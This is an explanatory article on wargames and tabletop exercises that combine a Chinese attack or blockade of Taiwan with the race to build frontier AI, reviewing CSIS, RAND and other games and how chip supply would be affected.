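# Wargames and tabletop exercises that combine a Taiwan conflict with frontier AI development

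## What a wargame is, and why Taiwan matters to AI development

In wargames that combine a Taiwan conflict with frontier AI development, people play out a Chinese attempt to take or subdue Taiwan together with a race between American and Chinese developers to build more capable AI. Frontier AI means the most capable AI models at a given time and the work of building their successors.

A Taiwan conflict and the AI race belong in one game because a war over the island could cut off the chips that AI depends on and set the two leading AI powers against each other. Most of the advanced chips used to train and run AI models are made in Taiwan, and the United States might well fight China over it. Yet the people who game the war and the people who game the AI race have mostly worked separately, and no published exercise appears to model both in full. Anyone building one has to borrow from two sets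 of games with rather different conventions, so it is important to use terms strictly.

### The parts of a wargame

A wargame is a structured simulation of a conflict in which people make the decisions and rules or umpires settle the results. Official definitions differ in wording but agree that people must make decisions. The US Defense Department's definition, which the US Government Accountability Office adopted in *Additional Actions Could Enhance DOD's Wargaming Efforts* (2023), requires players who make decisions and then respond to the consequences. Military exercises fall outside this definition because they move real forces and equipment. Computer simulations that run by themselves do too, and NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* classifies a game without human decisions as a form of analysis rather than a wargame. This distinction matters more now that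 an AI agent can play one of the sides.

A tabletop exercise is looser than a wargame, with few or no combat rules. Players in assigned roles discuss a scenario and decide how to respond. The *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020), a guide for exercise planners from the US disaster agency FEMA, groups tabletop exercises with seminars and workshops, where a facilitator leads the discussion.

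People use "wargame" and "tabletop exercise" loosely. In July 2026 members of Congress worked through a Taiwan crisis against an AI agent playing Beijing. The House Committee on Homeland Security called the event a "war game" in *House Homeland, China Select Members Participate in War Game Exercise* (2026). The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), the Washington think tank that ran it, called it a tabletop exercise in *Red Kraken*, even though the sides allocated tokens and a fixed rule decided who won each contest. How the organisers settled results is therefore a safer guide to the type of event than the label.

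An invented example shows how the remaining terms are used. Four teams, representing the United States, China, Taiwan and an American AI company, sit in separate rooms. A turn is one round of decisions and represents a set span of time in the scenario, in this case a month. Turn three opens with an inject, which is a piece of news or an event that the organisers give the players. Chinese coast guard ships have begun stopping freighters bound for Taiwan for what Beijing describes as customs checks. The American team has half an hour to respond. It orders the navy to escort the freighters and asks the AI company to lend a third of its computing power to the Pentagon for cyber defence. The Chinese team, which doesn't know about either decision, tells the coast guard to keep stopping ships but not to fire.

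The next step is adjudication, which means deciding what follows from the players' moves. The organisers have written a rule for escorts, under which six freighters in ten get through and a roll of one means a collision. The umpire rolls a four, so there is no collision. No rule covers the request to the company, so the umpire, a retired official, judges that the company would agree and that its next model would be delayed by two months. The teams hear the results and begin turn four with cargo running short and the new model late. A run, which is one complete playing of the game, has eight turns. Afterwards the organisers write an after-action report, which describes what the players did and gives the organisers' own conclusions.

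The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) names the two methods the umpire used in this example. The umpire used rigid adjudication, which follows fixed rules and data, for the escorts, and free adjudication, which rests on professional judgement, for the company. In a third, semi-rigid form, the umpire may overrule what the rules produce. A combined exercise will almost certainly need some mixture, because analysts have decades of data on ships and missiles but no comparable data on what governments do when one company's model pulls far ahead of the rest.

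A wargame differs from a seminar in that its results persist. *The Art of War(games)* (Breeze, 2025), a master's paper on US–China games, opens with the sinking of an aircraft carrier. The cardboard piece goes back in the box, and the player does without it for the rest of the game.

Injects deserve more care than their size suggests, because they give players something to interpret and let organisers shape the story. Unlike a live opponent's moves, these scripted events happen whatever the players do. In April 2023 the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, ran a Taiwan game for members of the House. The Taipei Times (2023) reported that players learned China was moving forces into position and bringing in blood supplies for treating troops, which hinted that this was not an ordinary drill. A player briefing from the Hoover Institution (2023) describes a similar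 series of events, in which the US Secretary of State meets Taiwan's foreign minister, a Chinese newspaper denounces the meeting, and China then holds large exercises around the island.

### Training, exploring and analysing

People run these exercises to train the players, explore what might happen, or analyse a question. *Wargames & the Scientific Method* (Murphy, 2017) sorts games similarly, by who is meant to learn from them and whether they produce or test hypotheses.

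In a training game, the players are the ones meant to learn. The organisers usually have some idea of what a good response looks like, and they steer events so that the players face the problems they came to practise. An exploratory game starts from an open question, such as what Washington would do if China seemed about to overtake it in AI. It allows almost any move, relies on the umpire's judgement, and produces a list of possibilities and worries. An analytical game addresses a narrower question, varying a few conditions and holding most others fixed. *The First Battle of the Next War*, by Cancian and Heginbotham, reports on a CSIS game of a Chinese invasion that was run 24 times. In one version Taiwan fought alone, while in the others American forces were heavily involved, according to Army Times' *In think tank's Taiwan war game, US beats China at high cost* (2022). Comparing versions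 in this way requires repeated runs under common rules.

The kind of result a wargame produces depends largely on how its question is worded. *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame*, an article on the defence website War on the Rocks, advises sponsors that broad questions tend to yield areas for later study and focused ones yield more specific hypotheses.

An exercise built for one of these purposes tends to serve the others badly. Haffa and Patton, who had played in and assessed large wargames run by the US military services, concluded in *Wargames* (2001) that no single game can train officers, inform outsiders, test concepts and evaluate future forces equally well.

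The best-known illustration is Millennium Challenge 2002, a $250 million American event that joined a wargame to live training for thousands of troops. Breeze retells what happened. Paul Van Riper, a Marine general playing the enemy, sank 19 US ships in the first ten minutes, an aircraft carrier among them. Had the ships stayed sunk, their crews could not have carried out the training they had come for. The adjudicator ruled that the attack would not have happened, refloated the fleet and restricted Van Riper's forces. As a way to rescue a training schedule this was defensible. As analysis it threw away the most informative result of the whole event. (Breeze also suspects that leaders wanted support for the coming invasion of Iraq, so the schedule may not have been the only motive.)

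Elizabeth Bartels, a game designer at the research organisation RAND, points out that structured games take considerable time to learn. A minister with three hours to spare may spend the first hour on the rules. Bartels also warns that open role-play can leave players firmly believing false ideas. That risk is probably greater with AI, because an official who has watched an umpire decide that an AI system blinded China's missile force will remember it and has no real event to compare it with.

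When exploratory games are used for analysis, their failures are harder to notice. If war breaks out just after an AI breakthrough in a single open-ended run, the run shows that somebody can imagine that path, but it cannot show that the breakthrough caused the war, because the organisers never played the same crisis without it. Analytical games are poorly suited to exploration because their rules contain only the moves their designers thought of beforehand.

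The UK Ministry of Defence quotes Francis McHugh of the US Naval War College, who recommended in 1966 that designers choose one primary objective and treat any other benefit as a bonus. The Schar Strategic Gaming Project's *Crisis Simulation* describes a 2026 university game about Taiwan that took roughly this approach. Its organisers wanted both to teach graduate students and to test how a crisis escalates, and they gave priority to teaching.

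### Taiwan, its chips and the export controls

The dispute over Taiwan goes back to the Chinese civil war. In 1949 the defeated Nationalist government withdrew to the island, and the Communists founded the People's Republic of China on the mainland. The People's Republic has never governed Taiwan, now a democracy of some 23 million people, but it claims the island and has not renounced force. Rapp-Hooper told a House committee that over five years China had significantly increased the scale of its military exercises around Taiwan and its standing presence in and around the strait (*PRC Coercive Innovation in the Face of Taiwan's Resilience*, 2026). After the congressional wargame of April 2023, a Chinese official complained that it was meant to embolden separatists, the Arizona Daily Star reported.

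The United States switched its recognition to Beijing in 1979 and ended its defence treaty with Taipei a year later. American law still provides for arms sales to Taiwan, but it contains no promise to fight, and successive governments have avoided saying whether they would. This policy, usually called strategic ambiguity, is meant to discourage Beijing from attacking and Taipei from declaring independence, since neither can be sure how the United States would respond. The organisers of a wargame therefore have to decide whether the United States fights or leave that decision to the American players.

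Taiwan matters to AI because of its foundries, companies that manufacture chips to other companies' designs. The largest is TSMC, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, which makes the leading AI processors for Nvidia and most of Nvidia's rivals. TSMC has opened factories abroad, including in Arizona, but the bulk of its most advanced production remains in Taiwan. The Taipei Times put Taiwan's share of the world's semiconductors at more than 60 percent in 2023, but that figure fits foundry production better than chip production as a whole.

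China cannot freely buy the chips TSMC makes. Since October 2022, the United States has used export controls, which are laws restricting what companies may sell abroad, to keep China from getting the most powerful AI chips and the machines that make them. The controls also apply to foreign manufacturers that rely on American technology, including TSMC. The US government has tightened and loosened them several times since then. They have pushed Chinese developers towards chips from China's own, less advanced foundries, so in a combined exercise the two sides would not lose equally if Taiwan's factories stopped.

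### Coupling

Coupling means that events in one crisis change the course of the other, in either direction. Without it, the two crises would be separate games, even if they were played in the same place.

A war over Taiwan could slow AI development. If fighting closed Taiwan's ports and cut its power, TSMC would stop shipping chips. American developers would keep the chips they had already installed, but the data centres they were about to fill would stand empty, and a model due next year would arrive late or be smaller than planned. Chinese developers might lose less, because export controls already restrict their access to chips. The war could therefore narrow the American lead in AI, even if China began it for other reasons.

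In the opposite direction, suppose a Chinese laboratory builds a model that finds software flaws faster than American defenders can repair them. Advisers tell China's leaders that for the next six months they could disrupt the ports through which US forces would have to deploy, but that the advantage will fade once the Americans catch up. Leaders who had been content to wait now have a reason to attack early, in large part because their AI lead is temporary.

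The July 2026 exercise for Congress tested part of this second link. The AI agent playing Beijing attacked American ports and logistics software during a Taiwan crisis, and CSIS estimated that the first round of port disruption would last roughly three to five days. But the crisis had already begun when play started, so the players could not learn whether such a capability would lead Beijing to start one. The crisis also had no effect on the supply of chips or the pace of AI development in the exercise.

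### The organiser's choices

Someone designing a combined exercise has to start with the war. Invasion has been gamed most thoroughly, largely by CSIS and RAND, but a blockade, a limited attack or a nuclear threat would give players different decisions to make. For the AI race, the main examples to draw on are Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about AI development, and an exercise by the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the "AI 2027" scenario. RAND's "Day After" exercises offer a way to game how a government responds to an AI crisis.

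The organiser then has to connect the Taiwan conflict to AI development. This means deciding how much a lost shipment of chips slows AI progress, which crisis sets off the other, how to fit a war of weeks and a technological race of years into one timeline, and what advanced AI may do in the fighting. These decisions determine who is needed to play China, the companies and the AI systems, and how much the umpires will have to invent. The organiser should also write down before the first turn what result would count as a finding, because almost any result will look like one after a dramatic game.

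## Modelling the invasion: the CSIS and RAND games

Designers have modelled invasion in more detail than any other kind of war over Taiwan, and the CSIS game that Cancian and Heginbotham describe is the fullest public example. Its designers, Mark Cancian, Matthew Cancian and Eric Heginbotham, published their account in January 2023 and set the war in 2026. They wanted to know whether a Chinese landing would succeed, what would most affect the result and how much each side would lose. They chose invasion because they thought it the most dangerous threat, without claiming that it was the most likely one. (CSIS later ran 26 games about a blockade, which it describes in CSIS's *Lights Out?*.)

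Every run begins after Beijing has decided to invade, and the China players cannot call the invasion off. That makes sense in a study of combat, but in a combined exercise it would remove the decision that an AI race might influence. A designer who borrows the combat rules therefore has to add the political decisions. The forces also need updating, because the designers projected them for a year that is now almost over.

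### How the CSIS game works

The players act as military commanders rather than presidents. Military Times described an August 2022 session in which retired officers, think-tank experts and government officials played around conference tables. One map of the Pacific showed American forces in blue, a second showed the Chinese view in red, and a detailed map of Taiwan lay in another room.

The two maps need different scales because infantry moves far more slowly than missiles. Each hexagon is about 600 kilometres across on the Pacific map and 30 kilometres across on the Taiwan map. A single counter on the Pacific map represents 24 fighters, 12 bombers, four submarines or a group of warships.

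Each turn covers three and a half days. The designers chose that length so that players could fight through several weeks of war in one day of play, which made it practical to run the game 24 times. But players give orders for half a week at once, so a commander whose attack fails on the first day can't change the plan for the second.

A turn begins with ground-launched missiles, most of them Chinese and aimed at air bases and ships. Aircraft, ships and submarines then carry out their orders. The rules determine how many Chinese transport ships survive, and therefore how many troops and supplies China can move across the strait. On the Taiwan map, the two armies fight over the ground around the landing. The designers worked out the effects of China's opening bombardment of Taiwan in advance and applied them in every run, so Taiwan loses most of its navy and much of its air force before the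 players make any decisions.

The most important number in the game is China's carrying capacity, which the designers measure in thousands of tons per turn. Landing a battalion uses part of that capacity, and so does supplying the troops already ashore. As ships sink, capacity falls while the army on the island needs more supplies. China therefore has to capture a port or an airfield, and keep it working, before it runs out of landing ships.

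The designers based China's landing rate on how fast American forces unloaded at Normandy and Okinawa late in the Second World War, which is generous to a military that has never done anything similar. In an alternative version, they cut China's capacity by 30 percent to match the British landing in the Falklands in 1982, where the troops had little recent practice and unloaded under threat of air attack. Even at the higher rate, China lands only about 8,000 troops on the first day, compared with the 90,000 the Allies landed at Normandy.

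History was less useful for weapons with little or no record of large-scale use. The designers saw no precedent, when they published in January 2023, for a mass attack with accurate ballistic missiles on defended targets, so they extrapolated from single launches and interceptor tests. They estimated the chance that each weapon would launch, find its target and get past the defences, and combined these estimates. Most of the rules use both historical evidence and estimates of this kind.

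The designers varied political choices between runs, deciding before play started whether American forces could strike mainland China and when they would enter the war, among other things. In the standard version, Japan lets American aircraft fight from bases on its territory but joins the war only if China attacks it. According to The Business Standard's *US could defend Taiwan from China*, the former Japanese officials and outside experts whom the designers consulted were comfortable with that assumption. The designers identified 25 uncertain assumptions. Even two possible values for each would give about 33.5 million combinations, so they usually changed several at once.

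The game includes only capabilities that a country has demonstrated or has firm plans to field, a rule that matters a great deal for anyone interested in AI. Players often proposed imaginative cyber operations or new weapons, but the designers left these out unless the country had shown it was capable of them. Each side has secret access to some of the other's computer systems. Each point of access supplies intelligence until the team uses it for an attack, which works once before the victim repairs the flaw. The American team could cut power to some Chinese ports and lower China's carrying capacity by 20 percent for a turn, but it could not black out eastern China. The game also leaves out cyberattacks on the American homeland and on military command systems.

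This restriction made sense for a war only a few years away, but exercises about frontier AI can't adopt it because they are largely about capabilities that no government has yet demonstrated.

### One rule with its numbers

The rule for anti-ship missiles shows how evidence can replace an umpire's opinion. Suppose Chinese bombers fire 25 supersonic missiles at a group of American warships. Cancian and Heginbotham estimate from the record of cruise missiles in the 1991 Gulf War that 15 percent will fail to launch or malfunction. The missiles fly so fast that the ships have only one chance to respond, and they fire two interceptors at each missile. Each interceptor works 70 percent of the time, so both fail in 9 percent of cases (0.3 × 0.3).

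A missile that gets through may still miss. The designers assume that 10 percent go astray on their own, and that jamming and last-moment defences stop 70 percent of the others. The chance that any one missile hits a ship is then:

0.85 × 0.09 × 0.90 × 0.30 ≈ 0.02

That is one hit for every 50 missiles, or about half a hit from a salvo of 25. Real battles produce more extreme results than averages suggest, so the designers add a 5 percent chance that the attackers blunder badly and a 5 percent chance that the defenders do. They then turn everything into a table for a 20-sided die:

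| Roll | Result for the group of ships |
|---|---|
| 1–6 | No hits |
| 7–13 | One hit |
| 14–17 | Two hits |
| 18–19 | Three hits |
| 20 | Whole group destroyed |

In the designers' example, 24 bombers launch 96 missiles at two destroyers and a cruiser. The die rolls are 13, 3, 15 and 2, which means three hits. Each ship takes one hit, which puts all three out of action.

The arithmetic behind this rule needs checking before anyone reuses it. Even without the roll that destroys the group, the table gives slightly more than one hit per salvo, twice what the listed percentages produce. Its odds closely match a last line of defence that stops 30 percent of missiles instead of 70, so either the text or the table probably contains a mistake. If so, the mistake makes warships look more fragile than the designers intended. Readers can find it only because the designers showed their working, whereas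 they couldn't check losses that an umpire just announced.

### What happened in the 24 runs

The designers counted a run as a success for the defence if Taiwan kept its autonomy, whatever the damage to its economy or the number of American dead. Most runs stopped after about six turns, or three weeks of war, often before the fighting on the island was over. Fixed rules had settled the battles up to that point, but the project staff then had to judge which way the fighting was heading.

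| Scenario group | Runs | Result | Length of fighting | US aircraft lost | Major Chinese ships lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (most likely assumptions) | 3 | Two Chinese defeats, one stalemate leaning against China | 14 days | 270 | 138 |
| Pessimistic | 18 | Mostly stalemates, no clear Chinese success | 21 days | 484 | 113 |
| Optimistic | 1 or 2 | Chinese defeat | 7 days | 200 | 129 |
| Taiwan alone | 1 | Chinese victory | 70 days | None | 34 |
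| Ragnarok | 1 | Chinese victory | About three weeks | No total given | Two-thirds of the landing fleet |

The figures for the first three groups are averages. The run counts come from the appendix to Cancian and Heginbotham, where they total 24. The main text gives 19 pessimistic runs and two optimistic ones, which would bring the total to 26, and some of the average losses vary slightly from page to page. The figures are therefore approximate, but these discrepancies don't change the overall picture.

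China always got troops ashore. In the base runs it ended with about 30,000 on the island, holding 7 percent of the territory and receiving supplies only by air. By then it had lost at least 90 percent of its landing fleet. The United States lost two aircraft carriers and seven to 20 other large warships in each of these runs. About nine in ten of the aircraft that the United States, Japan and Taiwan lost were on the ground when Chinese missiles hit them.

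The result depended heavily on one type of missile. The United States was expected to have about 450 long-range anti-ship missiles, and the American players used them all within the first week of every base run. It would also have about 3,650 of a related missile designed for targets on land. Public sources don't make clear whether that missile can hit a moving ship. The designers assumed in the base runs that it can, to a modest extent, and in the pessimistic runs that it can't. When they changed only that assumption, China still did badly. It did better when they also delayed the American response or slowed Taiwan's reaction to the landing. Even then, more of the stalemates leaned against China than in its favour.

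The players' choices also affected the results. One Chinese team held back so many forces to guard its own coast that it lost the invasion fleet in a single turn. American aircraft losses ranged from 90 to 774 across the runs, largely because some commanders rushed aircraft to bases within reach of Chinese missiles and others waited. Chinese teams usually attacked the bases in Japan, often after American aircraft had crowded onto them. On balance, the attacks helped China militarily, even though they brought Japan into the war.

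China won outright only in the two runs that took away most of Taiwan's help. When Taiwan fought alone, Chinese tanks reached the presidential palace in Taipei after ten weeks, and China suffered about 70,000 casualties in the ground fighting. The designers built the other run, called Ragnarok, by working out what China would need to beat both Taiwanese resistance and American intervention. In that run, Japan stayed neutral and closed its bases, and American bombers could no longer do much damage to the Chinese fleet. The United States lost four carriers, 43 cruisers and destroyers and 15 submarines, and Taiwan was still heading for defeat when play stopped.

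The designers concluded that a successful defence depends on four conditions. Taiwan must resist. The United States must join within days and at full strength, be able to use its bases in Japan, and have enough air-launched long-range anti-ship missiles.

The runs provide good evidence for the last three, because the designers changed those assumptions and saw the results get worse. They never tested the first. Taiwan keeps fighting in every run, since a surrender would end the game. Some specialists doubt that Taiwan would keep fighting. Lyle Goldstein, then at the US Naval War College, expected it to give up within a week or two, according to The National Interest's *The Scary War Game Over Taiwan That the U.S. Loses to China* (2020). If Goldstein was right, the number of missiles hardly matters. The designers did allow for weaknesses in Taiwan's army, but not for its government deciding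 to stop fighting. Mark Cancian told The Jerusalem Post, while the runs were still under way, that Taiwan had botched its move to an all-volunteer force and that the game reflected this.

### RAND's games and the Pentagon's

RAND's games have a much gloomier reputation, mainly because of remarks by one of its analysts, the former Pentagon official David Ochmanek. He told a Washington panel in 2019 that the American side loses badly when it fights China or Russia in RAND's games. Fox News, reporting the remark, put the number of games in the dozens. According to The National Interest, the American team in the Taiwan games consisted of military personnel with operational experience, including fighter pilots and specialists in cyber operations and missile defence. Ochmanek said they had been in shock for years at how weak their position was.

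Ochmanek warned that China could get its invasion fleet across the strait before the United States could come to Taiwan's aid. The Americans would then face landing on an island that China already held, which Ochmanek compared to Iwo Jima, one of the bloodiest battles of the Pacific war.

Senior officers have given similar accounts of the Pentagon's own games, and Cancian and Heginbotham collect several of these accounts. General John Hyten, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that the American plan for fighting had "failed miserably" in one game, partly because the American team lost access to its networks almost immediately. Clinton Hinote, an Air Force general, said in 2021 that the United States was losing its wargames faster than before.

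Outsiders can do little with such remarks because they seldom include the year of the war, the starting positions or even what counted as losing. Many Pentagon games are set as much as 20 years ahead to help decide which weapons to buy. The CSIS game's designers write that every earlier wargame about the military outcome of an invasion had been classified.

Several of RAND's published studies of a war with China are not wargames. *Dire Strait?*, by Shlapak, Orletsky and Wilson, examined the military confrontation between China and Taiwan. The Smith Richardson Foundation funded it, and later funded the CSIS game as well. In 2015 Heginbotham, then at RAND, led a comparison of American and Chinese forces in ten areas. The study did not combine the ten into a single picture of a war, but it recommended a unified model as the next step, and the CSIS game comes close to being that model.

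Another RAND study concluded that China could not win a severe war against the United States in 2025 and might be defeated, according to a sceptical review from the Lowy Institute. This conclusion can be reconciled with Ochmanek's, though the two sound like opposites. The study considered a whole war, short or long, while Ochmanek was talking about whether the United States could arrive in time to save Taiwan. China could take Taiwan and still come out of the wider war worse off.

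### Why the classified games look worse

Cancian and Heginbotham offer several explanations for the gap between their results and the classified ones, and they admit that these are informed guesses. The most convincing is that many military games use short turns and cover only the first few days of a war, after China has struck but before American reinforcements arrive. The CSIS runs also look terrible at that stage, with the United States typically losing both of its forward carriers in the first turn or two. If the designers had stopped there, they might well have reported a defeat.

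The purpose of the games also explains much about their results. Ochmanek has said that the games the United States loses do not necessarily show how a real war would go, because their main purpose is to find American weaknesses. RAND then uses those weaknesses to argue for reform. *A New Approach for the U.S. Armed Forces* (2024), a RAND interview with Ochmanek, called for fundamental changes in how the country fights. A harsh scenario is appropriate for finding weaknesses and is misleading only when someone quotes the result as a forecast.

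The other explanations concern method. Classified games can use detailed data on individual weapons, which may make a landing look faster than any real landing has been. Many also rely on a panel of umpires, whose opinions shape the outcome. Planners who fear underestimating an enemy may credit it with skills it has never shown. Before the 1991 Gulf War, classified models based on the Iraqi army's apparent strength predicted 20,000 to 30,000 casualties. Outside analysts who looked at how Arab armies had fought in the past predicted fewer and were closer to the actual number.

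Nobody outside government can settle whether the public CSIS game or the classified games are right, because the rules of the classified games remain secret. Goldstein, interviewed in The China Project's *Wargaming a Taiwan invasion scenario* (2023), understood the two kinds of game to take broadly similar approaches and thought the CSIS designers were too quick to dismiss the classified results.

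The designers argue reasonably that classified data would not have changed their results much. Such data can be wrong, and few people get the chance to challenge it. Classified tests of one US Air Force air-to-air missile suggested that it would hit 92 percent of the time, but in combat in Vietnam it hit 13 percent of the time. The designers accept, however, that classified information might lead to different results for cyber operations and space. That exception matters a lot for a combined exercise. Hyten's team reportedly lost its networks almost immediately, and the CSIS rules don't allow attacks on American command systems. A designer who wants to know what an AI-assisted cyberattack would do to an American defence of Taiwan will therefore get very little help from the best public model of that defence.

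### Chip factories and AI companies in the invasion games

The CSIS game has no rule for chip factories, and data centres and AI companies have no role in it. Several players raised the subject of chip factories, arguing that wrecking Taiwan's industry would disrupt supply chains worldwide. Cancian and Heginbotham add that Taiwanese manufacturers earn 61 percent of the world's revenue from making chips of 16 nanometres or smaller, which include the processors used for AI, but this did not affect play.

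Even so, the runs contain much of what a rule for chips would need. No cargo ship could reach Taiwan during the month the game covers. Almost all the Chinese teams bombed roads and bridges to keep Taiwanese troops away from the beaches, and some Taiwanese players destroyed their own ports and airfields so that China couldn't use them. After a successful defence, the designers expect an island without electricity or basic services. The game counts a run as a success if Taiwan stays free, even if it never ships another advanced chip. In 21 of the 24 runs the Chinese landed in the south, where Taiwan's defences are thinner. They often fought for the port of Tainan, a city where TSMC has some of its most advanced factories.

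The game is too short to show the problem, because after three or four weeks American AI developers would only just be starting to miss deliveries. Adding turns alone would not fix this, because the rules track missiles and battalions but not how long a damaged factory takes to reopen.

The two games by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) come closer to the economic side of a war, because their players had to make political decisions. In May 2022 CNAS and the NBC programme *Meet the Press* broadcast a game about an invasion in 2027, and CNAS published its report, *Dangerous Straits*, in June. The players had to manage allies, send signals about nuclear weapons and try to control escalation, and the game ended with nuclear weapons in use. CNAS played it once, with one group of players and one set of assumptions, so the result can't show which assumptions mattered. The CSIS designers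 considered adapting the CNAS system but decided against it because they wanted to fix the political decisions in advance and test the fighting.

In April 2023 CNAS ran its game for the House committee on China, and the committee's chairman was struck by how quickly the economic side escalated. Members of Congress spend much of their time on sanctions and trade, so it is not surprising that the economy became part of their game. The commanders in the CSIS game had no power over sanctions or trade. An organiser who wants to see what a government or a company would do about chips has to include players who can make those decisions.

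Adding those players to the CSIS rules and running everything as one large game calls for caution. In *Wargames Can't Tell Us How to Deter a Chinese Attack on Taiwan*, RAND researcher Heath (2023) argues that combat games can teach useful lessons about military problems, but that analysts should be wary of reusing them to study deterrence, alliances or how a war ends. Military and political questions need very different information, and it is extremely hard to design one game that treats both rigorously.

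A more modest approach is to start a slower game about AI development from one of the CSIS game's endings, such as a free Taiwan with ruined ports and no electricity. This would use the combat rules only to model combat, as they were designed to do. The organiser would still have to decide how badly the war had damaged the factories, and should tell the players that this was an assumption.

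## Choosing another kind of crisis: blockade, limited attack or nuclear threat

The kind of crisis an organiser picks largely determines what happens to Taiwan's chip factories, and so how long the players have to make decisions about AI. An invasion could wreck the factories or cut off their power within days. A blockade might leave the buildings intact but cause shortages of fuel and chemicals that reduce output over months. If China only makes threats, or strikes only military targets, the factories may keep running and become something to bargain over.

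### CSIS's blockade game

In *Lights Out?*, it is 2028 and China has declared a zone around Taiwan. Ships must stop at a Chinese port for inspection before they enter, and China may seize or attack any that refuse. CSIS gave each side four levels of escalation:

| Level | China | Taiwan and the United States |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Coast guard and militia ships board and seize merchant ships without opening fire | Taiwan's forces stay in or near their own waters |
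| 2 | Submarines and mines sink merchant ships | Taiwan's forces attack Chinese forces that interfere with shipping in the zone |
| 3 | All Chinese forces may attack ships in the zone, outside Taiwanese and Japanese waters | American forces join the fighting, but only in the zone |
| 4 | China also attacks Taiwan itself, American forces and possibly Japan | American forces also attack outside the zone, including mainland China |

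In 21 of the 26 runs, the designers fixed both levels of violence in advance, and project staff played 20 weeks of blockade one week at a time. Those runs show what each level would do to Taiwan, but not whether governments would stay at it. For the other five, the designers brought in 50 outside participants who could escalate, back down or negotiate. These free-play runs covered only three to five weeks because teams need time to argue.

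CSIS did not name winners in its blockade games because a blockade works if the other side gives up, and the designers could not know how much hardship Taiwan would bear.

Electricity matters most for the chip factories. Natural gas ran out after about ten days in every scenario. Without new deliveries, coal lasted about seven weeks and oil about 20 weeks. CSIS calculated that if nothing reached the island, electricity production would fall to 73 percent of normal in week 3 and to 24 percent in week 9. The chip factories would keep working until week 9 and then stop.

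They last that long because the designers cut power to other industries first. When electricity falls to 40 percent of normal, chip and electronics manufacturers lose 44 percent of their supply so that homes can keep a minimum. At 20 percent, they get only 8 percent of what they used before, and nearly all production stops.

A real government might choose differently. In an exercise by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, China used regulation and paperwork to restrict Taiwan's gas imports. According to the Taipei Times (2025), the organisers concluded that this could halve the grid's capacity and force Taiwan to choose between public services and manufacturers such as TSMC. That is a steeper drop than CSIS's. It is roughly what would happen if nothing replaced the gas, which generates almost half of Taiwan's electricity according to FDD (2025). In a combined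 exercise, the Taiwan team should make this choice itself, with Washington and the AI companies free to lobby, because it determines how long Taiwan can keep supplying chips.

The factories need open airspace as well as power. Their raw materials are light, so CSIS assumed that aircraft could bring in the hazardous gases and chemicals and carry out the finished chips. If China closed the airspace, the factories might run for weeks while American AI developers received no chips from them.

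The estimate of about two months may also be optimistic. CSIS's model includes Taiwan's last nuclear plant, which Taiwan shut down in May 2025 as the team was finishing the study. In a variant with no nuclear power, less coal and more gas, the economy reached crisis point in week 7. Extra fuel stocks and a rationing plan delayed the crisis point until week 18.

Some cargo got through in every actual run. When Chinese ships only boarded merchant ships and Taiwan held its forces back, 13 percent of the merchant ships arrived and nobody died. When Taiwan's navy and air force fought back, they sank hundreds of Chinese vessels, and electricity never fell below 61 percent. Taiwan could not cope alone with Chinese submarines and mines, and by week 10 it could meet only a third of its electricity demand. With American help against the submarines, it met all of its demand from week 7.

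The runs in which China bombed the power grid were the worst for chips. In one, American forces fought only inside the zone and cargo imports were back to normal by week 11, but electricity had fallen to zero in week 5 and never got above 10 percent again. When the designers assumed a tougher grid, with half the damage per bomb and repairs twice as fast, production averaged about 75 percent. An organiser should therefore first decide whether China attacks the grid, and then work out how many ships get through.

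The death toll rose steeply with the level of escalation. In the basic run with submarines and mines, 2,256 people died on Taiwan's side and 206 on China's. In the basic run of all-out conventional war, 20,529 died on the coalition's side and 13,515 on China's. These estimates cover the crews of lost ships and aircraft but not people killed on land.

### How the blockade spread

Two of the five free-play runs escalated into general war. In one, China first destroyed much of Taiwan's air force and navy, then attacked its energy system. The United States escorted convoys and struck Chinese airfields, China hit bases on Guam and in Japan, and Japan joined the war. CSIS reports 20,634 coalition and 3,620 Chinese deaths for this run in one passage, but 13,000 deaths in another. The other war grew out of a skirmish over a single convoy.

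Most teams had not wanted to escalate. They responded to what they saw as provocations with small moves, and the other side then responded to those. Players often misread a signal unless someone also explained it in words.

The conflict stayed smaller in the remaining runs. In one, China and Japan agreed to jointly escort Taiwan's merchant ships after about 500 deaths. Another stopped during talks about a Chinese demand that Taiwan's president resign and American forces leave. In the last, the United States refused to escort convoys and seized Chinese shipping at distant straits. Taiwan was left short of electricity, and each side was waiting for the other to give in. This last run is probably the best starting point for a game about AI, because such a standoff lasts long enough for missed chip deliveries to matter.

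China might also avoid calling its action a blockade. At CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025), Scott Swift, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, stressed that a blockade is an act of war and a quarantine is not. Beijing could present a quarantine as a domestic matter by alleging violations of Chinese law, including law on making or exporting chips. It could also keep trading with Taiwan. CSIS's model allows this trade to continue, partly because Chinese manufacturers put Taiwanese chips into more valuable products. A China team in a combined exercise might therefore let food and fuel through, keep buying chips and stop only chips bound for America. CSIS didn't test a quarantine this selective, but such a quarantine would put direct pressure on the American lead in AI at little military risk.

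A 2026 tabletop exercise in Taiwan imagined Chinese pressure and blockades in 2030, and the last of its seven moves concerned semiconductors and AI. The account in Domino Theory, a news site, describes discussion of banks, payments and foreign workers but no decisions about AI. Jason Hsu, a former Taiwanese legislator, said the organisers should have tested "single points of failure", and the gas terminals and chip factories would be obvious candidates.

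### A limited attack and an ultimatum

A blockade gives Taiwan's supporters weeks to organise. In August 2025, a group of 25 academics, analysts and current and former officials spent two days at Syracuse University planning the conquest of Taiwan from Beijing's perspective, and they considered quicker methods than a blockade. About half had expertise in the Chinese military or the Communist Party.

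In *A Wargame to Take Taiwan, from China's Perspective*, the organisers, Michaels and Williams (2025), describe the three plans that caused the most debate. China could fire a limited number of missiles and then issue an ultimatum, increase force gradually while leaving American forces alone, or try to cripple American forces at the outset. Many participants had expected a surprise attack on the Americans, but from Beijing's perspective it made little sense to start a war with a country that might otherwise stay out.

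The plan that Michaels and Williams found most plausible combines precise strikes on Taiwan's military with generous surrender terms, under which Taiwan would keep its democratic institutions and run its own local affairs. The participants weren't sure that anyone in Taiwan would believe such a promise after Beijing's crackdown in Hong Kong. They disagreed sharply about a blockade. Some thought it ideal for applying pressure gradually, while others thought it would prompt the US Navy to intervene.

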